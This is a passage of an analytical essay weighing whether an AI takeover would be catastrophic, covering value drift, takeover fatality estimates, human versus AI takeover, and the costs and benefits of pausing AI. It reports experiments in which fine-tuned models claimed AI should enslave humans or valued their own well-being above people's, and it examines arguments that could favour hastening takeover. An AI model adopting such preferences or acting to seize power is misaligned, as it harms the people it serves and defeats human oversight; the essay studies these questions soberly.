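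A third commenter quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI to dogs. Breeders control which dogs reproduce and select against aggression, so most dogs are friendly. Developers and customers likewise decide which AI models survive, and they want helpful ones. This is a reason to think a takeover is less likely. But by Boudry's own criterion, animals are feral when they escape human control over their breeding, and AI systems that had taken over would also have escaped human control over their selection. His comparison therefore gives little reassurance about what they would become after a takeover.

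### Does the speed of change matter?

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson asked Katja Grace whether people who fear AI object to the speed of value change or to the kind of change. In his own essay, Hanson treats speed as unimportant because he sees no reason to care about clock time rather than the number of events that creatures experience.

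Suppose each generation keeps 90% of the values of the one before. Human generations are about 25 years apart, so after a century people would keep 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of today's values. If AI systems went through the same changes ten times as fast, they would keep 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. But humans would also reach 1.5% after a thousand years. If the future lasts for millions of years, reaching that level 900 years earlier makes little difference to F, so Hanson has a point.

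Speed makes much more difference to people alive now. Minsky imagined mind children that think a million times faster than we do, for whom half a minute would seem like a year and an hour like a lifetime. With ordinary drift, the people who would most dislike the new values die before those values prevail, but with fast drift they would have to live under them and would have very little time to notice and correct a mistake.

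### Is there a human core?

The calculation assumes that all values can drift, but Grace doubted this. According to Lantz, she suggested that people change their minds about how to get what they want, while core values, such as enjoying their experiences, stay much the same. She would be happy to start liking different foods, but she wouldn't want to stop liking food. She thought AI systems could have almost any values, while human values are probably limited because humans are a particular kind of animal.

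Hanson replied that anthropology shows how varied human values can be, and that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. He also doubted that people know which of their values are fundamental. A hip hop fan might not mind losing one song if hip hop survived, or losing hip hop if music survived, or losing music if people still enjoyed something equally complex and skilful. He found no principle for deciding where to stop.

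Suppose Grace is right, and a core making up 30% of human values never changes. After forty generations, humans would keep 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9⁴⁰, or about 31%, of today's values. AI systems without the core would keep 1.5%. If a future's worth is proportional to the share of our values that survive in it, r is about 0.05. If humans had no such core either, r would be 1. So r depends much more on the size of any such core than on the speed of drift.

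History gives some support to both sides. Hanson listed changes that many people of the past would have hated, including the loss of their gods, less respect for elders and family lines, and more freedom in romance. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI whose conversation with Hanson is also paraphrased by Lantz, thought that most people from the past would come to approve of most modern values if they had time to reflect. He would also be mostly content with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, and he attributed this to features of biological humans. Both men were guessing what people of the past would think, and neither kind of evidence reveals much about minds that aren't human.

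Grace's example of a core value was having experiences and enjoying them. She would not want a world where nothing happened except a number growing in a ledger. Hanson answered that companies could give AI systems experiences if customers wanted that, and guessed that people would pay at least 5% more for a conscious cook or chauffeur. Grace thought some might prefer one without experiences. Customers also couldn't check whether an AI was conscious, so they would reward any that seemed to be.

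### Letting descendants choose

Grace also asked about delaying AI to gain more control over future values. Hanson thought a delay would probably make no difference in the long run, and that trying to reduce the risk of drift was neither feasible nor fair. Parents raise children to resemble them but let them choose some things for themselves. He compared control over AI with an attempt in 1960 to decide what all future computers could be like, and added that there is a lot people can learn only by building things. Grace pointed out that the engineers of 1960 did build the computers they wanted.

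Hanson mainly feared too much control. A civilisation afraid of strange descendants might coordinate to prevent change, never leave the solar system and slowly decay. He would rather have descendants who spread across the galaxies, even with very different values. This preference is a judgement about F, because he thinks a tightly controlled human future would be worth little.

The appeal to fairness is weaker for beings who don't exist yet. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. Someone diverts it to a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral duties. That person hasn't brainwashed Sally, because there was no Sally to brainwash. Letting our descendants choose their own values can't tell us which descendants to create. (Carlsmith adds that real AI training doesn't create minds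 from scratch, and raises more serious worries about brainwashing.)

Carlsmith also thinks Hanson's premise leads to the opposite conclusion. If human values would drift until the future was worthless by our standards, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to exert more control over human descendants as well as AI ones. Hanson might say that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith answers that almost everyone is glad of whatever process produced their own values, and that beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad of theirs. He proposes asking instead whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad they hadn't fixed our values. Aristotle would be, if reason could persuade him that slavery is wrong. Hanson can't easily give this answer, because he thinks reason has played little part in changing values.

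Carlsmith nevertheless shares some of Hanson's unease about controlling later generations, and he wants room for moral progress. But he rejects the idea that AI drift is nothing to worry about just because human values will drift too. Both kinds of drift could be bad.

Control may not be possible in any case. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition has driven some of the largest changes in history without anyone choosing them. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported larger populations, which won fights over land. Competition among digital minds could likewise change their goals, and might even remove consciousness if being conscious didn't help them work.

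But Assadi also describes a difference between AI and human descendants. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems need not die, and engineers might be able to copy them or reset them to an earlier state if their goals changed. Drift might therefore stop once AI systems held power. This would protect what people cared about if they had chosen the systems' goals well, but if the systems had taken power with bad goals, no later generation would reconsider those goals the way people eventually reconsidered slavery.

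### How values reach a child and a model

Hanson expects AI systems to acquire our values much as children do. Adults put young people in situations where they have to act as though they share adult values, and most eventually come to share them. Companies will likewise want AI systems that act as though they share customers' values, because those systems will sell.

Upbringing adjusts a child's mind that already resembles her parents' minds. Parents and children have similar bodies, so they feel hunger, pain and loneliness in similar ways, and a child whose parents tell her not to hit knows what being hit feels like. Evolution shaped her brain for living among people. She also needs other people all her life, which gives her a reason to keep caring what they think.

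A large language model starts with none of this. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of mostly human-written text, which teaches it how people describe hunger, kindness, revenge and fraud. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the answers and actions they prefer. So a model receives far more of human culture than any child does, but no human biology. Its text also comes from both good and dishonest people, whereas a child learns mostly from a few people who love her.

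Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from "companies will train AI to fit into the human economy" to "AI will have values like ours". Critics of arguments like Belrose and Pope's also point out that a system could behave well in training without having those values. Children can do this too, but they share needs with other people, which makes it more likely that their good behavior will grow into real concern for others.

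Two experiments from 2025 suggest how far the resemblance goes. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, further training on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code and not warning the user. They then asked it about other subjects, and on eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers.

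In a control version, the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, and training on the same code didn't have this effect. The model seems to have distinguished the two cases by what they implied about the assistant's intentions, as people do. The resemblance is real but not always comforting, because a model that has learned from human writing what a decent person is like has also learned what a villain is like. A few thousand coding examples were enough to move it towards the villain, whereas most children's values are harder to change.

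In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and calculated how much of one good each model would give up for another. Larger models chose more consistently. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Few people would defend that exchange rate between lives, and its developers are unlikely to have chosen it.

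These were answers to forced, hypothetical questions, and consistent answers don't prove that a model cares about anything. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-4o with much more capable models. But both experiments count against the idea, suggested by the word "descendants", that our values will pass to AI without much effort. In each, a model learned from people and ended up with preferences its makers probably didn't intend.

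Future AI systems may learn less from people. In *The future of AI*, Sutton predicts that AI will learn mainly from its own experience instead of human data, which he thinks will make it much more powerful. He co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he has also questioned whether AI systems' goals should always mirror human ones.

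Sutton can consistently call such systems our offspring because people would have designed them, and he doesn't claim that they would share our values. But the more they learned from their own experience, the less reason there would be to assume that they had inherited anything from human writing. Someone who is calm about AI successors because today's chatbots sound like us would have less reason to be calm if Sutton's research succeeded.

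## Does the case for worry assume that every takeover would be a catastrophe?

Pessimists can also confuse the two claims, by treating every takeover as a catastrophe without arguing for it. The usual case for worry has three steps.

1. AI systems take control of the world.
2. Most or all people die.
3. The future loses most of the value it could have held.

The chance of a takeover is p. Deaths are part of H, the harm to people now alive, and the lost future is (1 − r)F. A takeover doesn't guarantee deaths, nor do deaths guarantee a lost future, so someone who has shown that a takeover is likely still needs separate arguments about deaths and the future.

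Critics also sometimes miss that how likely a takeover is and how bad it would be are separate questions. A review in Lawfare of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that the risk of extinction from AI depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Answers to all three would help us estimate the probability of a takeover, but we still wouldn't know whether AI systems that had overthrown humanity would then kill everyone.

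### Why an indifferent AI might kill everyone

Soares argues for the step from takeover to death in an earlier essay, *But why would the AI kill us?* He considers an AI that doesn't care at all about people or any other sentient creature. It could burn everything alive on Earth for fuel. Even if it didn't, it might surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, so killing them would probably be easier than guarding against a rival.

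Soares thinks trade wouldn't protect us for long, because the AI could eventually turn our atoms into a better trading partner. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and many of those left are alive because people like horses. Human survival would likewise depend on the AI caring about us, and he thinks making it care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

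Much of the disagreement is about whether a superintelligence would care about us even a tiny bit, because sparing us would take very little of its resources. Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a superintelligence would give up only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output by leaving a gap in its solar collectors for Earth. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which he says Arnault would refuse.

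Christiano, commenting on Soares's essay, used similar numbers to argue the opposite. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Arnault may refuse a stranger's request for $77, but he surely spends that much on plenty of things he hardly cares about. So whether an AI would spare us depends less on how much it would have to give up than on whether it wants us to survive even slightly.

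Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most slightly human-like preferences in an AI wouldn't give people a slightly nice future. In their book's online supplement, they answer the question *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* with "Not in the way that matters." They add that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. For example, an AI that had learned to value human approval might be happiest with crude simulated people who praised it all day, and have no use for real ones.

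### How many people would die?

Christiano thought there was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. He thought AI systems' complete indifference to people was a less likely cause of those deaths than three others. AI systems fighting one another might seize resources that people need, weaker systems might have to kill or threaten people to win, and some systems might want something incompatible with our survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

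Greenblatt gives a more detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He counts only takeovers in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, so his figures don't cover the peaceful takeover that Barnett expects, in which AI systems earn and buy their power. His definition of death includes rewriting someone's mind without consent until they are effectively a different person.

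His largest source of deaths is industrial expansion, since factories spreading across the planet might boil the oceans. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and cost well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems would eventually reach. He puts the chance that they would have at least a small motive to do so at about 85%. They might care about us slightly, or other beings, such as aliens, might pay them to keep us alive. But he thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the systems were impatient, were racing one another or never got round to it. That leaves

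0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

or roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for AI systems with no wish to expand quickly, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion would cause extinction. He adds about 4% for systems that actively want to kill people and 5% for killing during the takeover or to hold on to power, for a total of roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of people who die is

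0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. An expected death toll of half of humanity also doesn't mean that half of humanity will probably die. One commenter thought a takeover would kill either nearly everyone or hardly anyone, much as most airliner accidents kill nobody and roughly half of the fatal ones kill everybody on board. The commenter argued that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and would either stop the AI systems in time or give them a reason to exterminate us.

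| Who | What they estimate, given a takeover | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Chance that billions die | About 50% |
| Greenblatt | Chance that everyone dies | About 25% |
| Greenblatt | Expected share of people who die | About 50% |
| Commenter who expects all or almost none to die | Expected share of people who die | About 89% |
| Commenter who is nearly certain of takeover | Chance that everyone dies | 10–30% |

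The last of these commenters found Yudkowsky's argument for takeover extremely convincing, and gave a 95% chance of takeover if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Multiplying this by the 10% to 30% chance that a takeover would kill everyone gives a 9.5% to 28.5% chance of extinction, and a 66.5% to 85.5% chance that AI takes over and some people survive. The commenter's probability of extinction is therefore one that some optimists might give, even though the probability of takeover sounds like Yudkowsky's.

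### From dead people to an empty universe

Yudkowsky and Soares don't simply assume that a future without people would be worthless. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another part of the supplement, they say that both the deaths of people alive now and the long-run future matter. Killing everyone would be "a grotesque tragedy in its own right", even if something good came afterwards. They also care about minds that run on computers and have values unlike ours, and they would like humanity to build superintelligence one day.

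They expect the future to go badly even by that broad standard. A superintelligence might not be conscious, and if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Because few possible minds value variety for its own sake, it would probably use its head start to stop other civilisations from developing. In a parable by Soares, an AI burns every human child for fuel, then does the same to young alien civilisations, and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches.

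*Losing the Future*, also in the supplement, describes both harms. In its account, everyone dies, and the long-term future is then likely to be empty, with the stars enclosed to harvest their energy and "nobody and nothing" happy about it. The book's ending also considers an AI meeting aliens hundreds of millions of years from now, and the supplement's *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* explains that the chapter is partly meant to convey what is at stake.

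These are arguments for the third step, but they depend on a prediction about what AI systems would want, and a parable about one AI can't show how common AIs like it would be.

The argument becomes harder to follow when someone defends the claim about deaths by appealing to the loss of humanity's future. When Christiano challenged him, Soares replied that AI systems might keep a few people on an asteroid or sell them to an alien zoo, but that this "doesn't much matter" next to securing the rest of the universe for a good civilisation. One reader objected that Soares had first argued that AI would kill us and was now arguing that survival would be pretty bad anyway. Soares answered that his essay was only about AI that is utterly indifferent to us, and that he had never claimed this point alone shows we will all die.

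Both positions are consistent, but they will worry different people. Another commenter said that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. If pessimists say that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, when they are surer that humanity will lose the galaxies, they frighten people with the claim they have less evidence for. The commenter compared this to climate activists falsely warning that missing an emissions target will soon kill everybody. Soares denied misleading anyone, because he thinks nearly every likely future under such an AI involves something he would call death. He also suspected that many people who say they care only about themselves and their families would change their minds if they thought about it more.

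Greenblatt says it shouldn't much affect most people's decisions whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of humanity. He has "typical worldviews" in mind, and adds that people would lose power and the future would probably be much worse in either case. Suppose that killing everyone alive would be a harm of 10, that F is 90, and that an AI-run future would be worthless. Then D is 2.5 + 90 = 92.5 if a quarter of people die and 9 + 90 = 99 if nine-tenths do, a difference of about 7%. For someone who counts only people now alive, D is 2.5 or 9, so the higher death toll makes a takeover 3.6 times as bad. (Even the lower toll is two billion people, which is reason enough to try to prevent it.)

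A takeover with no deaths separates the two harms completely. The commenter who gave the 95% figure thought that survivors might get one galaxy out of the roughly four billion that civilisation could reach. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes the related point that a superintelligence that kept humanity around could look after it as well as possible within a fixed allowance of resources. One galaxy would give everybody alive today more than ten stars each. Almost all of F is lost if value grows in proportion to resources and the AI systems waste their share, but hardly any is lost if one galaxy is enough for nearly everything worth having. Few people have had to decide which of these they believe, but a pessimist who calls this outcome a catastrophe has to persuade them that the other galaxies matter or that losing control is terrible in itself.

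### Worse than what?

D is the loss compared with a future in which people stay in charge. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, instead compares an AI takeover with one person or a small group using AI to take over the world. He thinks AI takeover is a serious risk, but leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse.

Davidson starts by comparing how people and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and people still often profit from behaving badly. Developers can watch AI systems constantly during training and try to reward only good behaviour. Davidson finds today's systems kinder, more patient and more honest than most people.

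The comparison should be between the people and the AI systems that might seize the world, though, and those are unlikely to be average. Davidson thinks a person who did would probably be self-obsessed and manipulative, and might be vengeful or sadistic. An AI that did would be one whose training had gone wrong. We also know less about what AI systems will value than about what people value, so the worst AI systems may be much further from the average than the worst people are.

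He thinks the human ruler might improve once in power, since a person who already has everything gains little by mistreating others. But he expects a human ruler to make more disastrous mistakes than an AI, for example in handling threats from rivals, although one who followed AI advice could avoid these. However, he also worries that companies will train future AI systems mostly on automated tasks that reward using resources well and skipping anything unnecessary. Such systems might waste large parts of the future, though he still expects them to create a lot of value.

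Several people disputed the comparison. One commenter argued that AI systems are much more likely than people to cause extinction, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead, and that people can recover from a dictatorship but not from extinction. Another replied that past tyrants needed other people's cooperation, but a ruler who could replace anyone with an AI might not keep many people alive, and with AI's help might never die or lose power.

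Even if Davidson is right, an AI takeover could still be a catastrophe. Suppose the future is worth 100 if people broadly keep control, 10 if AI takes over and 5 if a dictator does. AI takeover beats dictatorship but costs 90 compared with ordinary human control. If we expect that preventing an AI takeover would leave a 40% chance of a dictator, the future we would be protecting is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 5 = 62,

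and the loss from an AI takeover falls to 52. If a dictator were certain, the AI takeover would count as a gain of 5. Nothing about the AI systems differs between these cases. A pessimist who sets D at 90 is therefore assuming that humans would share power afterwards, and an optimist who cites Davidson to show that takeover would be fine is assuming the opposite.

### Which AI systems would take over?

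Davidson's point about averages connects p to D. Suppose that 70% of the AI systems we might build have good values and would take over with a probability of 2%, while 30% have bad values and would take over with a probability of 20%. The probability of a takeover is

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.014 + 0.06 = 0.074,

or 7.4%. Bad systems account for 0.06 of that, so they are behind 0.06/0.074, or about 81%, of takeovers.

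Suppose a takeover by bad systems does a harm of 100 and one by good systems does none. An optimist who expects a takeover to be fine because AI will probably be nice will put D at 30, but the correct figure is 81. That raises the expected harm from 2.2 to 6.0.

Good news about AI does lower both numbers. Suppose new research persuades the optimist that 85% of possible systems have good values. The probability of a takeover falls from 7.4% to 4.7%, a drop of more than a third. The share of takeovers by bad systems falls only from 81% to 64%, a drop of about a fifth. So evidence that AI systems are usually benign is mostly evidence that a takeover won't happen. (The pattern reverses once fewer than about one system in nine has bad values, because p can't fall below the 2% at which good systems take over.)

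A takeover is strong evidence that an AI has bad values only if AIs with bad values are much more likely to seize power than AIs with good ones. Davidson thinks the difference may be modest. In his view, whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects law and property and accepts correction, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. Developers might fail to teach AI systems to accept correction and still succeed in teaching them to care about people. One commenter was less hopeful, because if alignment is hard, AI systems will be more likely to want power and will also have worse values.

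The table keeps 70% of systems good and 30% bad, and varies how often each kind takes over.

| How often good and bad systems take over | Probability of takeover | Share of takeovers by bad systems |
|---|---|---|
| Good 2%, bad 20% | 7.4% | 81% |
| Good 6%, bad 10% | 7.2% | 42% |
| Good 80%, bad 90% | 83% | 33% |

Two people could agree that the risk of takeover is about 7% and disagree by a factor of two about how often a takeover would be a disaster. Many pessimists argue that takeover is likely because power is useful for almost any goal. But if so, good systems would seek power nearly as often as bad ones, so these pessimists can't treat a takeover as much evidence that the systems behind it were bad.

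Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by arguing separately that hardly any system companies might build with today's methods would have good values. If only 1% did, bad systems would carry out about 99% of takeovers, even at the rates in the last row. But their third step then depends on this claim about values. If researchers found that training usually gives AI systems a real concern for people but doesn't make them any less willing to take power, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to lower their estimate of D but would have no reason to lower p.

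## How does indifference to takeover change the case for pausing AI?

People who want to pause AI development accept a delay in exchange for a lower risk. Suppose governments stopped companies from training more powerful systems for a few years, and researchers used the time to get better at controlling the ones they had. The probability of a takeover would fall from p₀ to p₁, and everyone would wait longer for the medicines and wealth that advanced AI might bring. If c is the cost of waiting and D, the harm of a takeover, stays the same, the pause is worth having when

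(p₀ − p₁) × D > c.

Suppose a pause would cut p from 10% to 8% and cost 1 point, on a scale where D is 100. It would save 0.02 × 100 = 2 points, so it pays. Someone who agreed with both forecasts but put D at 40 would find that it saved only 0.8 points, and would oppose it. From outside, this person would look just like someone who thought pauses don't work. (A pause could also raise p, for instance if careless developers ignored it and caught up.)

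### Why delay once looked almost free

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an argument for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If a civilisation used each star to power computers that performed 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind took 10¹⁷ operations a second, then each century of delay in settling those stars would mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives. Even counting only biological people, at ten billion per star, each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. It seems to follow that a utilitarian should care about speed above almost everything else.

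Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should prioritise safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny part of the time available, while a catastrophe that prevents settlement wastes all of it. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. That figure follows if a civilisation could use the stars for a billion years and would produce the same value in each, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million. On the same assumptions, a ten-year pause would lose one hundred-millionth of F, the value of the human-run future, and would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than one in a hundred million.

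The meaning of "astronomical waste" has since changed. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on an effective altruism site, people who use the phrase to argue for caring about the long-term future usually mean the loss if expansion fails, for example because an asteroid kills everyone, rather than the loss if it is delayed.

### Why an AI takeover may differ from an asteroid

Barnett describes a "standard case" for delaying AI among effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. It combines Bostrom's conclusion that reducing existential risk matters far more than speed with the claim that delaying AI would reduce existential risk. Barnett objects that Bostrom's argument is a poor fit for AI, because an asteroid that wiped out complex life would leave nobody to settle the galaxies, whereas AI systems that replaced us could settle them.

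Bostrom's wording gives this objection some support. He wanted to maximise the probability that colonisation eventually happens, and the "intelligent life" in his definition of existential risk may include AI systems.

In the formula, the objection multiplies the value of a safer future by 1 − r, where r is the value of the AI-run future as a fraction of the human-run one. A one-percentage-point cut in the risk of takeover is then worth a delay of (1 − r) × 10 million years, which is Bostrom's original 10 million years if r is 0 and no delay if r is 1.

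Barnett finds it plausible that an AI-run future would produce about as much value as a human-run one (r is about 1), but he says he didn't make a strong claim that it would. He argues that the standard case for delay needs the premise that AI systems would produce less value, and that its supporters rarely defend this premise. A utilitarian could argue for delay because AI systems wouldn't be conscious, or because misaligned ones would cause immense suffering. Since he has seen few such arguments, he suspects that most supporters are motivated by attachment to the human species.

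One commenter answered that it is a very strong claim to say the two civilisations have comparable value, and that Barnett couldn't shift the burden of proof by calling people who reject it speciesist. This limited point seems right, since someone who says a pause isn't worthwhile needs a value for D just as much as someone who says it is. Barnett replied that the uncertainty is symmetric, but this doesn't show that r is 1.

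Another commenter doubted that species loyalty explains the standard case, because many of its supporters expect the future to belong to digital copies of human minds, which carry no human genes. Barnett answered that preferring copies of humans to other AI systems is still a preference for a species, in a slightly wider sense. But people could also prefer the copies because they expect them to be happy and care about one another. We know that humans are capable of both, and a faithful copy of a person seems more likely to share those traits than a system that a company trained to be useful.

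### How much indifference it takes to defeat a pause

Most people who are drawn to indifference aren't certain of it. Suppose someone gives 60% to r being 1 and 40% to r being 0, and thinks all the harm of a takeover lies in the lost future, so H, the harm to people now alive, is 0 and F is 100. Their D is 0.4 × 100 = 40. The pause saves 0.8 points but loses 1, so it isn't worth it. It would break even if they gave 50% to each value of r.

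Now suppose that 20 of the 100 points are harm to people now alive, which indifference doesn't touch. Then

D = 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 52,

and the pause saves 1.04 points, so it only just passes. The break-even credence rises to 62.5%.

| Credence that r is 1 | Points saved if all the harm is to the future | Points saved if 20 of the 100 are harm to people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
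| 50% | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 |

Even someone certain that r is 1 still has some reason to pause if they count people now alive. If H is 20 and the pause has a cost of 1, it would have to cut p from 10% to 5% to break even.

The value of a pause also depends on what the 60% refers to. It might be a credence in a philosophical claim, such as that AI systems can be conscious, which would apply to every takeover alike. Or it might be a forecast that 60% of takeovers would be by systems that deserved to succeed us. In that case, 6 of the 10 percentage points of takeover risk are harmless and 4 are catastrophic, and a pause is more valuable the more of the catastrophic kind it prevents. If researchers spent the time learning to recognise and correct badly motivated systems, the 2 points they removed might all come from the catastrophic 4. The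 pause would then reduce expected harm by 2 points, the same as if its supporter had never considered indifference. The pause is worthwhile as long as more than half of the takeovers it prevents are catastrophic.

A commenter on Barnett's essay thought that AI systems that seized power violently, especially before 2035, would be among the less worthy successors, and that a society that deliberated carefully could design much better ones.

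### When the future is astronomically large

The percentages in the table depend on F being only a few times larger than H, and they change completely on Bostrom's scale. A ten-year pause that cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point would add 0.01 × (1 − r) × F in expected value and lose 0.00000001 × F through delayed settlement. The loss would exceed the gain only if r were within a millionth of 1. Someone who thinks r is either 1 or 0 would therefore need to be more than 99.9999% sure that it is 1 to reject the pause on these grounds. Even at 99% credence, the expected gain would be ten thousand times the loss.

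So anyone who accepts astronomical stakes can't use moderate doubts about r to argue against a pause, so long as r can't exceed 1. If it can, the same arithmetic can count against a pause. If the average r is 1.01, for example, preventing a takeover loses value, and cutting its probability by one percentage point does as much harm as 100,000 years of delay. With stakes this large, moving the average r from slightly below 1 to slightly above it turns an overwhelming case for a pause into an overwhelming case against one. The length of the pause and the value lost by waiting hardly matter.

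The same reasoning can go beyond opposing a pause and support hastening a takeover, including one that kills people who never agreed to the exchange. On the smaller scale, with H at 0 and F at 100, suppose someone thinks r is equally likely to be 0 or 3. The average r is then 1.5 and D is −50, so a policy that raised the probability of takeover from 10% to 12% would be a gain of 1 point. If H is 20 and F is 80, D is still negative, at −20.

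Anyone whose case against a pause depends on an average r above 1 should say so. Many people who would listen to the claim that a pause has too many downsides would reject the claim that we should make takeover more likely, and they can't object to the second claim if they hear only the first. Anyone who can't accept the second claim needs a different argument against a pause.

Barnett points out in the comments that one could argue for acceleration because delay might entrench human values that are worse than those AI systems would have. He doesn't recommend hastening takeover, but offers this as a counterpart to the argument for delay, to show that neither acceleration nor delay is a safe default. He also warns against acting on a 51% chance that delay is better, because policy based on such fragile estimates would keep reversing.

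The warning is fair, but it doesn't make waiting as risky as hurrying, because people can end a pause but may not be able to end a takeover. One commenter thought we should study what AI systems want before letting them replace us. He added that researchers are currently bad at telling what an AI system is thinking, and that this will get harder as systems become better at strategy and lying. If he is right, the need for this research is a reason to slow down while today's systems are still relatively easy to study.

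### When only people now alive count

Barnett's other argument gives no weight to the distant future. He says human extinction would be a terrible outcome for the people alive at the time, even if the AI systems that replaced them mattered just as much. But waiting would also harm people alive now, he argues, because AI powerful enough to threaten humanity should also be powerful enough to cure diseases and slow ageing. He concludes that people who think the risk of extinction is relatively low, for example below 15%, have a practical reason to favour acceleration, while those who think it is high have a reason to favour delay.

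When a commenter challenged this, Barnett worked through an example. The commenter had once given 2% as a cautious lower estimate of existential risk from AI, and Barnett assumed that a ten-year pause would halve it. He also assumed that about 68 million people a year would die during the pause whom AI-driven medicine could have saved, for a total of 680 million deaths, or about 8.3% of everyone alive. So the pause would lower each person's chance of being killed by AI by one percentage point but expose them, on average, to an 8.3% chance of dying from something AI could have cured. Even if a two-year pause cut the AI risk by the same one point, it would add more risk than it removed, because the chance of dying from something AI could have cured would be about 1.7%.

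If everyone's death counts as 100, then D is 100 and c is 8.3, so a ten-year pause has to lower the risk by 8.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the pause halves the risk, the starting risk has to be 16.6%, close to Barnett's 15%.

The commenter agreed that a pause would be bad if it lowered the risk by less than about one percentage point a year and future lives counted for nothing, but he expected a notably larger reduction. Better evidence about what safety researchers achieve in a year would help settle this disagreement over how much a pause would lower the risk.

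The 680 million figure is also doubtful because it assumes that AI would prevent every death during the pause, including deaths from old age. If medicine improved more slowly and could have prevented only a quarter of them, the loss would fall to about 2.1%, and a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a little over two percentage points. Barnett treats deaths from old age as comparable to deaths in war because he expects AI to extend lives greatly. If AI gave an eighty-year-old only two more years, counting deaths would overstate the harm of the pause.

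A delay would also harm some people much more than others. The commenter, who was in his mid-twenties, thought slowing down was worth it for him personally because he was unlikely to die of natural causes within twenty years. Barnett replied that about 4.3% of American men aged 25 die before they are 45, which he said was comparable to his own estimate of the chance that AI would kill him in the next twenty years. The commenter then estimated his own chance of dying at 1.5% to 3%, much of it from accidents and suicide, which AI might do less to prevent. Barnett also asked whether the commenter had any elderly relatives he cared about. Even a short delay might mean that an eighty-year-old misses a cure.

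Another commenter argued that Barnett's H leaves out most living people's wish for humanity to continue, which extinction would frustrate even if everyone lived out a normal lifespan. Barnett answered that people who cared so much about humanity would save far more of their income for distant generations. The commenter replied that saving money does almost nothing to prevent extinction, and that people would predictably vote against trading a much higher risk of extinction for a few extra years of life. Nobody has held that vote, but the commenter is right that savings are weak evidence of how much people care about humanity's survival. If this wish doubled H from 20 to 40 in the earlier example, a person certain that r is 1 would need the pause to cut p by 2.5 points instead of 5.

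Bostrom had described the same conflict in 2003. He wrote that someone who cares only about people who exist or will exist would have to balance the risk of their dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills the species. He didn't say which risk should count for more. He returned to this trade-off in 2026, and the economist Chad Jones has modelled it. Someone can accept all of this and still think that takeover would be a disaster, because the argument raises c without reducing H.

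### What each side of the 2026 debate is arguing about

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). They wanted society to have "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but didn't call for a pause. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies and governments have to prepare in advance to cooperate, or it will be too late.

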